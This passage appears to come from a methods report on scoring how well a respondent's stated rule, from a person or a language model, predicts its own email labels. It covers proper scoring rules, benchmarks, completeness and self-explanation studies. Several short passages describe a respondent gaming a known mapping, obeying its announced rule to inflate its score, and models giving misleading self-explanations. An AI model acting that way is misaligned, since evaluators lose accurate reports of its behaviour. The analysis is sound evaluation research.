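*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which scores the confidence of AI agents, uses the limit in the top row. The evaluator must choose the limit before seeing the held-out labels, because otherwise the evaluator could use the labels to supply hedges that the respondent left out. In the bottom row, for example, the limit of 0.14 matches the share of exceptions in the inbox, and "always" and "never" would score better than "usually" and "rarely". The hedged rule would score 0.410, because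 clipping would also move "rarely" from 0.10 to 0.14.

The evaluator must clip the forecast itself, not just the loss. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, shows that the log score stops being proper if the evaluator only puts a floor under the probability of what happened. Suppose the floor is 0.05 and the respondent marks 97% of its boss's emails. An honest forecast of 0.97 has an expected loss of 0.119, while a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of 0.090, because its loss is zero when the respondent marks the email and the same as the honest forecast's when it doesn't. If the evaluator clips the forecast itself, both forecasts become 0.95 and have the same expected loss. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* proves that the best forecast is then the true probability, or the nearest allowed value if the true probability is outside the limits.

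### Which score to use

The Brier score is probably better than the log score as the main score to report for a stated rule. It has an upper limit, splits into discrimination and miscalibration, and doesn't require a clipping limit. *RCProb* reports it alongside the log score partly for that last reason.

The log score is better when confident mistakes are very harmful or the class is rare. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, explain this in terms of decisions. Suppose an assistant uses the forecasts to decide which emails deserve an immediate alert. Missing an important email might be twice as bad as a needless alert, or a hundred times as bad. The Brier score in effect averages the harm from the assistant's mistakes over every way of dividing a fixed total harm between the two errors, with equal weight on each division.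 The log score puts more weight on the divisions where one error is much worse than the other.

The log score also suits comparisons between two sets of forecasts, because the difference between their totals is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, counts this among the log score's main advantages. In the inbox, the overclaiming rule totals 46.35 and the hedged rule totals 40.55. If the emails are independent, the difference of 5.80 means that the observed labels are about 330 times as probable under the hedged rule's forecasts of 0.70 and 0.10 as under the overclaiming rule's forecasts of 0.95 and 0.05.

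The true probabilities have the best expected score under every strictly proper score, but these scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) describe a Covid-19 forecasting team that ranked sixth under the log score and second under another proper score. Their results mostly concern continuous quantities, so they don't show which way the scores will differ for email labels. Still, an evaluator who reports only one score should choose it in advance.

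### More than two classes

Suppose the respondent sorts emails into "urgent", "later" and "ignore". The log loss is still the negative logarithm of the probability given to the class the respondent chose. The Brier loss becomes the sum of the squared errors over all three classes. Some evaluators divide this sum by the number of classes, as *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) does when it scores language models' forecasts of events. With two classes, dividing gives the modern Brier score, while the undivided sum is Brier's original score.

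The log score ignores how a forecast divides the remaining probability, but the Brier score doesn't. Take an email that turns out to be urgent:

| Forecast for urgent, later, ignore | Brier loss (sum) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.406 | 0.734 |

The forecast in the second row gave the right class less probability, yet it has the better Brier loss because it spread the remaining probability more evenly over the wrong classes. Bickel notes that students would probably find this unfair in an exam. In practice, the rankings under the Brier and log scores rarely differ much. He compared the two scores on multiple-choice tests taken by 1,030 Stanford students, who assigned probabilities to four possible answers. The rank correlation between the scores was at least 0.906 on every question and 0.991 for the whole exam.

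Neither score accounts for any order among the classes. If an email turns out to be urgent, a forecast of 0.70 for "urgent" and 0.30 for "later" gets the same penalty as one that puts the 0.30 on "ignore", although "later" is closer to "urgent". The ranked probability score, which *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) describes as a strictly proper score for ordered classes, accounts for the order by applying the Brier score to each dividing line, which here means whether the email is at least "later" and whether it is "urgent". The first forecast then gets a penalty of 0.09 and the second 0.18.

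Stated rules also need a convention for dividing leftover probability. "I usually treat emails from my boss as urgent" gives "urgent" 0.70 but doesn't specify how to divide the other 0.30 among the remaining classes. Dividing it in proportion to their base rates is the closest equivalent to using the base rate for cases the rules don't cover.

### What propriety does and doesn't guarantee

Brier wanted a score that gave weather forecasters no reason for "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they expected. A proper score does this for a forecaster who chooses a probability, knows how the evaluator will score it and wants the best expected score. These conditions can hold when a respondent supplies its own numbers, but not when it states a rule in words without knowing that anyone will convert the words into probabilities.

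For such a respondent, the score still measures how well its words predict its labels under the chosen mapping. Gneiting and Raftery distinguish between using scores to encourage honest forecasts and to evaluate forecasts. But a respondent can score well without being candid. Suppose it privately believes that it marks nearly every email from a colleague, but says "usually" only to sound modest. Its forecast for those emails is 0.70, with an average Brier loss of 0.170. If it had candidly said "always", the loss would have been 0.183.

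A respondent that knows the mapping has an incentive to pick the word whose number will score best, which may not be the most accurate word. If it expects to mark 84% of emails from colleagues, and its strongest available words are "usually" (0.70) and "always" (0.95), the Brier score favours "always" because 0.95 is closer to 0.84, even though the respondent expects to leave 16% of those emails unmarked. The log score favours "usually" until the expected share reaches about 85%. Training a language model to improve its score under a fixed mapping could teach it to choose words this way, but letting the respondent state a number removes the problem.

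Even with numbers, the guarantee has limits:

- **The respondent may not know its own frequency.** Buchweitz and colleagues argue that propriety formally guarantees honesty only when the forecaster knows the true distribution. For yes-or-no labels this seems too strict, since a respondent that is torn between 70% and 90% still does best, by its own lights, to report its average estimate of 80%. But an honest estimate can be wrong.
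- **It may not care only about the expected score.** Bickel cites a calculation in which a forecaster with one kind of risk aversion believes 0.90 and does best to report about 0.64 under a Brier-type score. He finds that such distortions are usually much smaller, and that the log score is the least affected in many situations.
- **It controls the outcomes.** A weather forecaster can't make it rain, but a respondent that has announced "always" and "never" can obey its own rule on the held-out emails. Its Brier score would then be 0.0025, even if it had labelled quite differently before. With a language model, separate conversations prevent this.

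### How uncertain the score is

A Brier score of 0.122 comes from one sample of 100 emails, and another sample would give a different figure. Hoessly simulated this variation for forecasts equal to the true probabilities, which were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the simulation, 95% of the Brier scores fell between 0.144 and 0.190 with 300 items, and between 0.154 and 0.179 with 1,000 items.

For a real respondent, the evaluator can estimate the uncertainty in a score by bootstrapping. The evaluator draws 100 emails at random, with replacement, from the 100 held-out ones, computes the score for the new set, repeats this a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the inbox, this range is roughly 0.08 to 0.16 for the Brier score and 0.30 to 0.52 for the log score.

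To compare two rules, the evaluator should score both on the same resampled emails and compute the difference between their scores. The hedged rule beats the overclaiming one in about 70% of resamples under the Brier score and about 85% under the log score, so 100 emails are too few to show which would predict new labels better. At the same rates, establishing the difference would take about 370 emails under the log score and about 1,600 under the Brier score. This is consistent with the likelihood ratio of 330, which only compares how well two fixed sets of numbers fit these particular labels, while resampling estimates how easily the ranking could change with other emails.

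What to resample depends on the question:

- If the question is how well this respondent describes its labelling, resample emails. Emails in one thread tend to get the same label, so whole threads should stay together.
- If the question is how well respondents in general do this, resample respondents, each with all of its emails.

Suppose 20 respondents label 100 emails each, and their Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of their average score is 0.05/√20, or about 0.011. Treating the 2,000 labels as independent would give about 0.005 if the individual losses vary as much as in the illustrative inbox. The smaller figure understates the error because all the labels from one respondent share one rule and one way of using words. If everyone labels the same emails, the evaluator should resample both respondents and emails.

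Labels can also vary when nothing about the email changes. A language model may mark an email important in one run and not in the next, and people are sometimes inconsistent too. The evaluator can check by having the respondent label every held-out email several times, without access to its earlier answers. If it marks an email in a share r of the runs, the average Brier loss for that email is

(p − r)² + r(1 − r)

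The second term is noise that no stated rule could predict. With only k runs per email, the observed shares understate this noise on average, so the evaluator should multiply the noise estimate by k/(k − 1). Repeated labelling can therefore show why 8 emails from colleagues went unmarked. The respondent may leave the same 8 unmarked every time, in which case a fuller rule, such as one with an exception for newsletters, might have predicted them. Or it may mark each email from a colleague in 80% of runs, so that a different 8 or so go unmarked each time. Both cases give the same score in a single run, but the respondent has left something out of its rule only in the first.

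If a model labels 100 emails ten times each, the 1,000 labels are not independent, so the evaluator should keep all the labels for one email together when resampling. A language model's stated rule may also vary between runs. If it does, the evaluator should collect several statements of the rule, score each one and report the spread. Picking the best one afterwards would be another way of tuning on the held-out items.

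## Comparing the rule with base-rate and fitted-model benchmarks

A Brier score of 0.122 may be good or poor, depending on how hard the labels are to predict. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be a striking success for predicting stock movements from past returns but very weak for predicting the movement of the Earth.

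When a class is rare, even a poor forecast can have a low Brier score. In the inbox where the respondent marks only 2 emails in 100 important, the respondent's rule is "I often mark emails from the legal team important; otherwise I rarely do." With 0.66 for "often" and 0.10 for "rarely", this rule has a Brier score of 0.036, which looks far better than 0.122. But forecasting the base rate of 0.02 for every email would score 0.020, so a reader would predict this respondent's labels better by ignoring the rule and using the base rate.

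A skill score corrects for this by comparing the rule's loss with the loss of a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (loss of the rule) / (loss of the reference)

The skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than the reference, and negative for worse ones. With the base rate as the reference, the colleague rule has a skill of 1 − 0.122/0.236 = 0.48, so its loss is 48% lower than the base rate's. The legal-team rule has a skill of −0.84.

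The evaluator should take the base rate from the training half, because a forecaster couldn't know the exact share in the held-out half. Skill scores are also noisy. If we resample the 100 held-out emails as described in the previous section, the 48% skill score ranges from roughly 31% to 65%.

Pres and colleagues used a similar skill measure to compare a model's stated coin probabilities with its own simulated flips. Their reference was the average share of heads over all coins. For coins that the model had learned only from examples of flips, skill was −0.23, so its stated probabilities were worse than giving every coin that average. Training for consistency raised skill to 0.65. On ten coins left out of that training, skill rose from 0.24 to 0.64.

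### Four forecasts for the same inbox

The base rate is the least demanding benchmark. Two others show how much better the respondent's description could have been:

| Forecast | Brier score | Improvement on the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate, 0.38, for every email | 0.236 | 0 |
| The stated rule, with 0.70 and 0.10 | 0.122 | 0.114 |
| Training frequencies for the rule's own conditions, 0.80 and 0.10 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
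| A model fitted to all recorded features | 0.090 | 0.146 |

The training frequencies keep the respondent's distinction between colleagues and everyone else but replace the hedges in the rule with the shares observed in the training half. The fitted model is trained on the same 100 labels but can use everything the evaluator recorded about an email, such as whether it is a newsletter, carries a deadline or asks a question. Its score of 0.090, like the rest of the inbox example, is illustrative.

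The rule achieves 97% of the improvement that its own conditions allow (0.114/0.118) and 78% of what the fitted model achieves (0.114/0.146). The gap of 0.004 between the rule and the training frequencies comes from the wording, including any error in the mapping. The gap between the training frequencies and the fitted model is seven times as large, at 0.028, and comes from what the rule leaves out. Asking the respondent for a more exact word than "usually" would therefore gain little here, and it would be more useful to ask which emails from colleagues it doesn't mark.

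The legal-team rule has the opposite problem. With the observed frequency for each condition, it would have a loss of 0.018, only 9% better than the base rate. With its own probabilities, the loss is 0.036, twice as high. Nearly all of the avoidable loss comes from the rule's hedging words or the way they were mapped to probabilities.

A rule can also beat the fitted model, especially if the respondent has labelled few items. That would mean the rule conveyed more about the respondent's labelling than the model could learn from the training labels.

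### Completeness

The percentages in the inbox are close relatives of the measure that Fudenberg and colleagues call completeness:

completeness = (naive loss − theory's loss) / (naive loss − lowest achievable loss)

The naive loss is the loss from a crude forecast, such as a random guess. The lowest achievable loss is that of an ideal forecaster who sees only the features the theory uses and knows exactly how they relate to the outcome. Even this forecaster incurs some loss, because cases with identical features can have different outcomes.

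They applied the measure to theories in behavioural economics. Cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people value gambles, was 95% complete, although its mean squared error of 67.38 would mean little to most readers. Of the models they tried for how people imitate random sequences, the best was only 24% complete. A theory that is 95% complete can't improve much without new features, while one that is 24% complete is missing patterns in the features it already has.

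The lowest achievable loss can be estimated with a lookup table, which gives the best forecast for every combination of features in the training data. For a rule with one condition, the table has two entries, the inbox's training frequencies for colleagues and non-colleagues. So the rule is 97% complete with respect to the one feature it mentions.

A lookup table isn't practical for all the recorded features. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that the method needs enough observations for each combination of features. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so most wouldn't occur among 100 training emails. The evaluator has to fit a model that generalises from similar emails instead, and that model may fall short of the ideal. The 78% therefore probably overstates the rule's completeness with respect to all recorded features, because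 a better model would lower it.

A stated rule also differs from an economic theory in having no parameters to fit. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate each theory's parameters from training data before scoring it, whereas the respondent's words and a fixed mapping determine every forecast in advance. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) similarly evaluates theories using predictions that require no training data. Because a stated rule is not fitted to data, it can easily do worse than the naive forecast, which makes its completeness negative.

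A good score is more impressive from a rule with a fixed mapping than from a flexible model. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes both completeness and restrictiveness, which is low for a model that can approximate many different patterns of data. Such a model may be nearly complete simply because it is flexible. A rule with a fixed mapping fits only one pattern, so flexibility can't explain its score unless the evaluator has tuned the mapping.

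### Choices in fitting the benchmark

The evaluator can make a rule look better by comparing it with a badly fitted model, so the report should describe these choices:

- **Training size.** A model usually improves with more labels. The evaluator can fit it to 25, 50 and 100 emails and plot the three losses. If the loss is still falling at 100, the benchmark underestimates how predictable the respondent is.
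- **Model class.** Logistic regression adds up the effects of the features, while decision trees can also learn exceptions such as "colleagues, unless it is a newsletter". It is worth trying both. Fudenberg and colleagues checked their lookup tables against a large set of decision trees and found comparable but slightly worse performance.
- **Regularisation.** This is a penalty on large coefficients, which keeps forecasts closer to the base rate. Without it, a logistic regression with many features may separate 100 training emails perfectly and then give forecasts near 0 or 1, which can ruin its log score on new emails.
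- **Items.** Every respondent should label the same training items and the same held-out items. The evaluator then fits a separate model to each respondent's labels.

The evaluator should choose the model class and the strength of the penalty by cross-validation within the training half. Tenfold cross-validation, for example, splits the training emails into ten parts, fits the model to nine, scores it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been used for scoring. Choosing the model that does best on the held-out half would give the benchmark an unfair advantage over the rule.

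Using the same items matters because skill depends on the mix of items. Suppose another evaluator tested the illustrative rule only on emails from colleagues. Forecasting the base rate of 0.80 for every email would give a loss of 0.160, while the rule's loss would be 0.170. The rule's skill would fall from 48% to −6%, even though its wording and the respondent's behavior had not changed. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a theory's completeness also changed with the games or gambles in the experiment.

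Fudenberg and colleagues mention an older proposal to express a theory's value as the number of observations that would predict equally well. In the inbox example, someone who already knows that the sender matters and estimates the two frequencies from N labelled emails has an expected loss of about 0.118 + 0.25/N, where the second term comes from estimation error. The stated rule has an excess loss of 0.004, so it is worth about 62 labelled emails. "Always" and "never", scored as 0.95 and 0.05, have an excess loss of 0.0105 and are worth about 24.

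### The ceiling set by inconsistent labels

No forecaster can perfectly predict a respondent that labels the same email differently on different runs. If the respondent marks an email in a share r of runs, the unpredictable part of the Brier loss for that email is r(1 − r), as given in the previous section. The evaluator can estimate the average of this loss across emails from only two runs. The two labels for an email disagree with probability 2r(1 − r), so the estimate is half the share of emails whose labels disagree.

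Suppose 12 of the 100 held-out emails get a different label on the second run. The lowest achievable Brier score is then about 0.060, and the largest possible improvement on the base rate is 0.236 − 0.060 = 0.176. The stated rule achieves 65% of this improvement and the fitted model 83%. Two-thirds of the fitted model's loss of 0.090 is unavoidable, but without the second run the evaluator might have attributed all of it to missing features.

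The second run has to be independent of the first. People may remember their earlier labels, which would make them look more consistent than they are, so it helps to wait and to mix the repeated emails with new ones. A language model has to be run with the same settings as before. If those settings make it always pick its most probable answer, it may give every email the same label in both runs, and the ceiling will be close to perfect prediction.

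### Stated weights and fitted weights

Long before language models existed, psychologists compared people's accounts of how they made judgements with models fitted to those judgements. A participant judges many cases that differ in a few cues, such as job applicants with different grades and experience. A researcher regresses the judgements on the cues to estimate each cue's weight, then compares these estimates with the weights the participant claims to use. By 1971 there was enough research on regression and Bayesian models of judgement that a review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein took up most of a journal issue. Edwards (1971) introduced that issue in *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing*.

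*Ingredients of intuitive regression* reports an experiment in which people learned to predict a quantity from a single cue, the simplest version of this task. The weights inferred from their predictions were more accurate than the weights they stated. Participants were also better at finding a workable scheme than at following it consistently. This fits the colour study by Nemitz and colleagues, where a threshold inferred from people's labels matched those labels far better than the threshold they stated.

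How much insight people seem to have into their own judgements depends on whether the researcher compares weights or forecasts. Suppose a participant claims to give two cues equal weight, but the regression gives one of them three times the weight of the other. If the cues have the same spread and are unrelated, forecasts from the two sets of weights have a correlation of 0.89. If the cues themselves have a correlation of 0.8, as cues in real life often might, the forecasts have a correlation of 0.99. Fitted weights are also least reliable when cues are closely related, because the regression can't separate their effects on the participant's judgements.

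Scoring the forecasts of the stated rule and the fitted model on the same held-out emails avoids much of this dispute, because the evaluator doesn't need to decide whose weights are right. However, a wrong description can still get a good score. If nearly all emails from the company's address come from colleagues, a respondent that looks only at the address can claim to look for colleagues and score almost as well as if it had described its rule correctly. The evaluator can catch this only if the held-out emails include some where the two cues disagree, such as an automatic notice from the company's address.

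### Predicting models from their explanations

Researchers studying language models often replace the mapping with a reader, either another model or a person. The reader predicts the respondent's answers with and without the respondent's explanation, and the improvement in the predictions measures how informative the explanation is. Mayne and colleagues ran the largest such experiment among the studies covered here.

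Their yes-or-no questions came from seven datasets. Six covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, employees leaving a company and customers' responses to a bank's marketing. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The researchers paired 7,000 questions with slightly different cases, such as the same patient at another age, and had the five predictor models guess the answers for those cases. The predictors could see the original question and the model's answer whether or not they were given the explanation.

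If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

This is a skill score for the error rate, with the uninformed predictor as the reference. These are the results for six of the 18 models:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
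| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

All 18 models had a positive gain overall. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models. The subject mattered more, with an average gain of 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, some models' explanations made predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B.

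An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. However, the definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right without the explanation, so the 5–15% presumably includes some cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway.

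Mayne and colleagues also measured how much a model's inconsistency limits the possible gain. They had two models answer the same questions many times and calculated the accuracy of a hypothetical predictor that always knew each model's most common answer. Its gain would have been 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 46% and 38% of these ceilings, so inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall. They add that a faithful explanation should mention this uncertainty, but they never saw one that did. If stated rules also omit it, evaluators will often have to score unhedged rules from respondents that should have hedged.

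The reference in this experiment is also weaker than a base rate. The predictors saw one answer from the model but not how often it answered yes. Qwen 3 0.6B gave the same answer to almost every question, so always predicting its usual answer would probably have beaten the 69.5% that the predictors achieved with its explanations. An evaluator who uses a model as the reader should therefore give it the base rate in both conditions.

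### Measuring the gain in nats

Accuracy misses any change in a predictor's confidence that doesn't change its answer. If a predictor instead gives a probability, the evaluator can use the log score. Let p₀ be the probability it gave, without the explanation, to the answer that turned out to be right, and p₁ the probability with it. The gain per item is

mean of ln(p₁ / p₀)

An explanation's gain is the log score without it minus the log score with it, measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms (one bit is 0.693 nats). An explanation that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.60 to 0.90 gains 0.41 nats, even though accuracy doesn't change. One that lowers it from 0.60 to 0.10 loses 1.79 nats, so a few badly misleading explanations can cancel the benefit of many helpful ones.

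Mayne and colleagues' published accuracies don't include these probabilities, but we can roughly estimate the scale. If a predictor is right 71% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.71, its log score is 0.602. Raising both the accuracy and the probability to 81% would lower the log score to 0.486, an improvement of about 0.12 nats per question.

A rule with a fixed mapping works the same way, with the base rate as p₀. In the inbox, the base rate has a log score of 0.664 and the stated rule has 0.406, so the rule improves on the base rate by 0.26 nats per email. This means that the probability it gives the actual label is, on geometric average, about 1.3 times what the base rate gives. A perfect forecast would improve on the base rate by 0.664 nats per email.

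Measuring the gain in nats avoids ratios, which become unstable when the reference is already good. But the largest possible gain still depends on the base rate. In the inbox with 2 important emails in 100, a perfect forecast could gain only 0.098 nats per email, so the evaluator should report the gain next to the reference's log score.

### What the reader already knows

How much an explanation improves a reader's predictions may depend as much on the reader as on the explanation. Among Mayne and colleagues' predictors, Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9% with the explanations, while Gemini 3 Flash improved only from 79.4% to 84.2%, because it already predicted well without them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found the same pattern with yes-or-no questions on general knowledge. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about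 30 points and a stronger judge's by about 15. They also helped human participants.

Any sensible explanation might produce part of the improvement, whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The effect seems real, but around nine-tenths of the gain remained after the swap.

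In another experiment, Hong and Roth (*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, 2026) gave a judge one model's step-by-step reasoning and asked it to predict the answers of either that model or a different one. The questions were about short passages of text. Llama's reasoning raised exact matches by 24.0 points when the judge was predicting Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for other models. The reasoning often contained facts from the passage that helped answer the next question, whichever model was answering.

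Conversely, a reader can get good results while making little use of the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, such as ones that identify the occupation of the person described. The classifier got half of the test items wrong, so a reader who always gave the correct class would match it on 50%. Yet readers who saw only the task and the class names matched it on more than 70% in several datasets. Adding explanations changed few predictions, and three of the four reader models improved only slightly. For one set of medical occupations, an explanation that linked "dentist" to professors and scholarships scored the same as one that linked it to teeth and dentistry.

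Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" didn't solve the problem, because readers then did best with a dummy explanation that only revealed which class each label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including a dummy like this as a benchmark, using several reader models, and testing more items that the classifier gets wrong. Gains from explanations were clearest for emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the readers' own knowledge helped less. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, explanations had a much larger effect, so the problem varies with the task.

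A fixed mapping can't ignore the rule in this way. It contains no information about email, so any difference between its forecasts must come from the respondent's clauses. (The coder does know about email, which is one reason to use two coders who can't see the labels.) But a mapping also can't identify obvious clauses. Most people would guess that emails from colleagues are more important than others, and a respondent who says so gets full credit against the base-rate benchmark. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general, which suggests that such guesses can account for much of the accuracy.

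To separate self-knowledge from common sense, the evaluator can add two benchmarks:

- forecasts from readers who know the base rate and see the emails but not the rule
- the rules of other respondents, scored with the same mapping on this respondent's labels

If readers without the rule scored 0.140 in the illustrative inbox, the stated rule would beat them by only 0.018, though it would still beat the base rate by 0.114.

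Training can also make a model easier to predict without its explanation, which leaves less for the explanation to add. Pres and colleagues found this when they trained a model to follow its stated rules on handling requests. A second model's accuracy in predicting refusals without the rule rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, and the normalised gain from the rule fell from −0.09 to −0.29. These figures imply that accuracy with the rule rose slightly, from about 71% to 72%. The researchers think the vague rules pushed the model towards the generally well-behaved responses that an outsider would expect anyway. When they trained the model to change its rules instead, accuracy without the rule was almost unchanged at 73.2%, so a change in the benchmark doesn't explain the large gain in that case.

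This problem affects a fixed mapping only if the labels become more lopsided. If training led the respondent to mark nearly every email as unimportant, the base-rate loss would shrink, leaving little for any rule to improve. But if the respondent kept its base rate of 0.38 and became more conventional, marking more colleagues' emails as important and fewer of the others, the base-rate loss would stay at 0.236. The rule "usually if from a colleague; otherwise rarely" would then get a better score, although a reader with common sense would find it less informative. An evaluator comparing a respondent before and after training should therefore report the loss of each forecast as well as the percentages, since a percentage can change even when the rule predicts the labels just as well as before.

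## Testing whether the result depends on the mapping

The inbox scores so far mostly read "usually" as 0.70 and "rarely" as 0.10. Another evaluator could defend other numbers, so it is worth checking which conclusions would survive them. For the Brier score, a short formula gives the effect of any change. Suppose a clause covers a share w of the held-out items and the respondent gives the label to a share q of those. Compared with forecasting q itself, forecasting p adds

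w(p − q)²

to the Brier score. This is the clause's part of the miscalibration computed earlier, which was 0.004 for "usually" at 0.70. Doubling the error would quadruple the cost. Under the log score, the addition is w times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

### Other values for "usually"

In the table, "rarely" stays at 0.10 and only "usually" changes. The last column gives the number of labelled emails that the rule is worth, calculated with the formula from "Comparing the rule with base-rate and fitted-model benchmarks".

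| "Usually" | Brier score | Log score | Skill against the base rate (Brier) | Worth in labelled emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.134 | 0.432 | 43% | 16 |
| 0.70 | 0.122 | 0.406 | 48% | 62 |
| 0.85 | 0.119 | 0.399 | 49% | 250 |
| 0.95 | 0.127 | 0.451 | 46% | 28 |
| 1.00 | 0.134 | infinite | 43% | 16 |

The Brier score barely changes, which fits the remark by Srivastava and colleagues that small changes to their table mattered little. The rule beats the base rate's 0.236 in every row, and would do so unless "usually" fell below about 0.26. On the log score, the rule beats the base rate's 0.664 as long as "usually" is below about 0.997. But the last column ranges from 16 to 250 emails, because it divides by the excess loss, which is close to zero when "usually" is near 0.80. If an evaluator reported only that the rule is "worth 62 labelled emails", that figure would mostly reflect the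 choice of 0.70 for "usually".

The labels are not enough to determine which value is right. With 40 emails, the observed share of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.06. If the respondent's long-run rate were 0.70, it would still mark 32 or more of 40 emails about one time in nine. The observed labels are 2.8 times as probable at a rate of 0.80 as at 0.70.

"Rarely" needs the same check. Its assigned value matters more here than the one for "usually" because it is close to zero and applies to 60 emails. Reading "rarely" as 0.01 would add only 0.005 to the Brier score but 0.087 to the log score, which is more than reading "usually" as 0.95 would add.

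No mapping can bring the rule's Brier score below 0.118, the score it gets with the observed frequencies as forecasts, so the fitted model, at 0.090, scores better whatever numbers are chosen. The legal-team rule ("I often mark emails from the legal team important; otherwise I rarely do") scored worse than the base rate. Lowering "rarely" from 0.10 to 0.02 would not change that unless "often" were below 0.38, and the provisional table puts "often" at 0.50.

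### Two respondents who choose different words

Rankings of respondents are much more fragile. Suppose a person and a language model both mark 80% of the emails from colleagues. The person says "usually" and the model says "almost always". Here are their Brier scores on those emails under three mappings:

| "Usually" | "Almost always" | Person | Model | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.1825 | 0.1625 | Model |
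| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.1700 | 0.1700 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.1625 | 0.1825 | Person |

The respondents' behaviour is the same in every row, but shifting the values assigned to both words by 5 points changes the winner. That shift is well within the spread of human readings.

With p₁ for the person's word and p₂ for the model's, the difference between their scores is

(p₁ − q)² − (p₂ − q)² = (p₁ − p₂)(p₁ + p₂ − 2q)

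The sign depends on whether the midpoint between the two numbers is above or below q, so an evaluator can check a ranking like this one without a sweep by comparing the midpoint with the observed frequency. If the midpoint is 0.83 and the observed frequency is 0.80 with a standard error of 0.06, the ranking is uncertain even if everyone accepts the mapping.

The result also depends on the choice of score. At 0.70 and 0.90, the person does better on the log score, 0.526 to 0.545, because it penalizes the model's exceptions more heavily. Under this score, the two tie at about 0.69 and 0.89.

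There is a dispute of this kind over Stastny and Lehner's comparison of intelligence reports with a prediction market in which analysts traded on the same questions. According to Mandel, the mean Brier score was 0.188 for the market and 0.252 for the reports. But the market produced numbers directly, while readers supplied the numbers for the reports, and the readers' scores ranged from 0.145 for the best to 0.362 for the worst. A different choice of readers could plausibly have changed the ranking.

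### A shared mapping or each respondent's own

An evaluator can map a hedging word to the same probability for every respondent, or to the probability each respondent says it means by the word. Both approaches aim to be fair. With a shared mapping, two respondents who state the same rule and give the same labels get the same score. With separate mappings, respondents who mean the same thing get the same forecast even if they word it differently.

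Suppose the person gives 80% as the meaning of "usually" before labelling the held-out emails, and the model gives 90% for "almost always". With these numbers, the person scores 0.160 on the colleagues' emails and the model scores 0.170. With the shared mapping, which assigns 0.70 to "usually" and 0.90 to "almost always", both score 0.170. The person's score is 0.010 worse under the shared mapping because readers take "usually" to be weaker than the person meant.

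Whether that penalty should count depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Separate mappings are fairer if the evaluator wants to know how well each respondent understands its own labelling, because a mismatch in vocabulary would distort that measurement. If the rule is meant to inform strangers, the shared mapping is fairer, because they will read "usually" in the ordinary way and misunderstand a respondent that meant something else.

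Separate mappings, however, are easier to abuse, because a respondent could call any habit "usual" and supply the right number, making the word irrelevant. Shared mappings have a different problem when a comparison includes both people and language models, because the published norms come from people and many models attach higher numbers to the same words. In that case, it seems best to report scores under both mappings, since the difference between them shows how much of the ranking comes from vocabulary.

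Mandel suggests translating the official probability words in intelligence reports into numbers using the analysts' own best equivalents, those of real or mock readers, or the midpoints of the official ranges. The first method gives each respondent a separate mapping, while the other two apply one mapping to everyone. An evaluator could score the forecasts with all three to see whether the result changes.

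### Varying the whole mapping

There are several ways to vary more than one number at a time.

**Sweep over published ranges.** The evaluator takes a low and a high value for each word from published sources and scores every combination. For the inbox, "usually" might range from 0.60 to 0.86, which would cover about two-thirds of readers' numbers for "likely". "Rarely" might range from 0.07 to 0.16, the averages for "rare" and "seldom". The Brier score ranges from 0.118 to 0.136, so even the worst combination does slightly better than the readers who saw the emails but not the rule, who scored 0.140.

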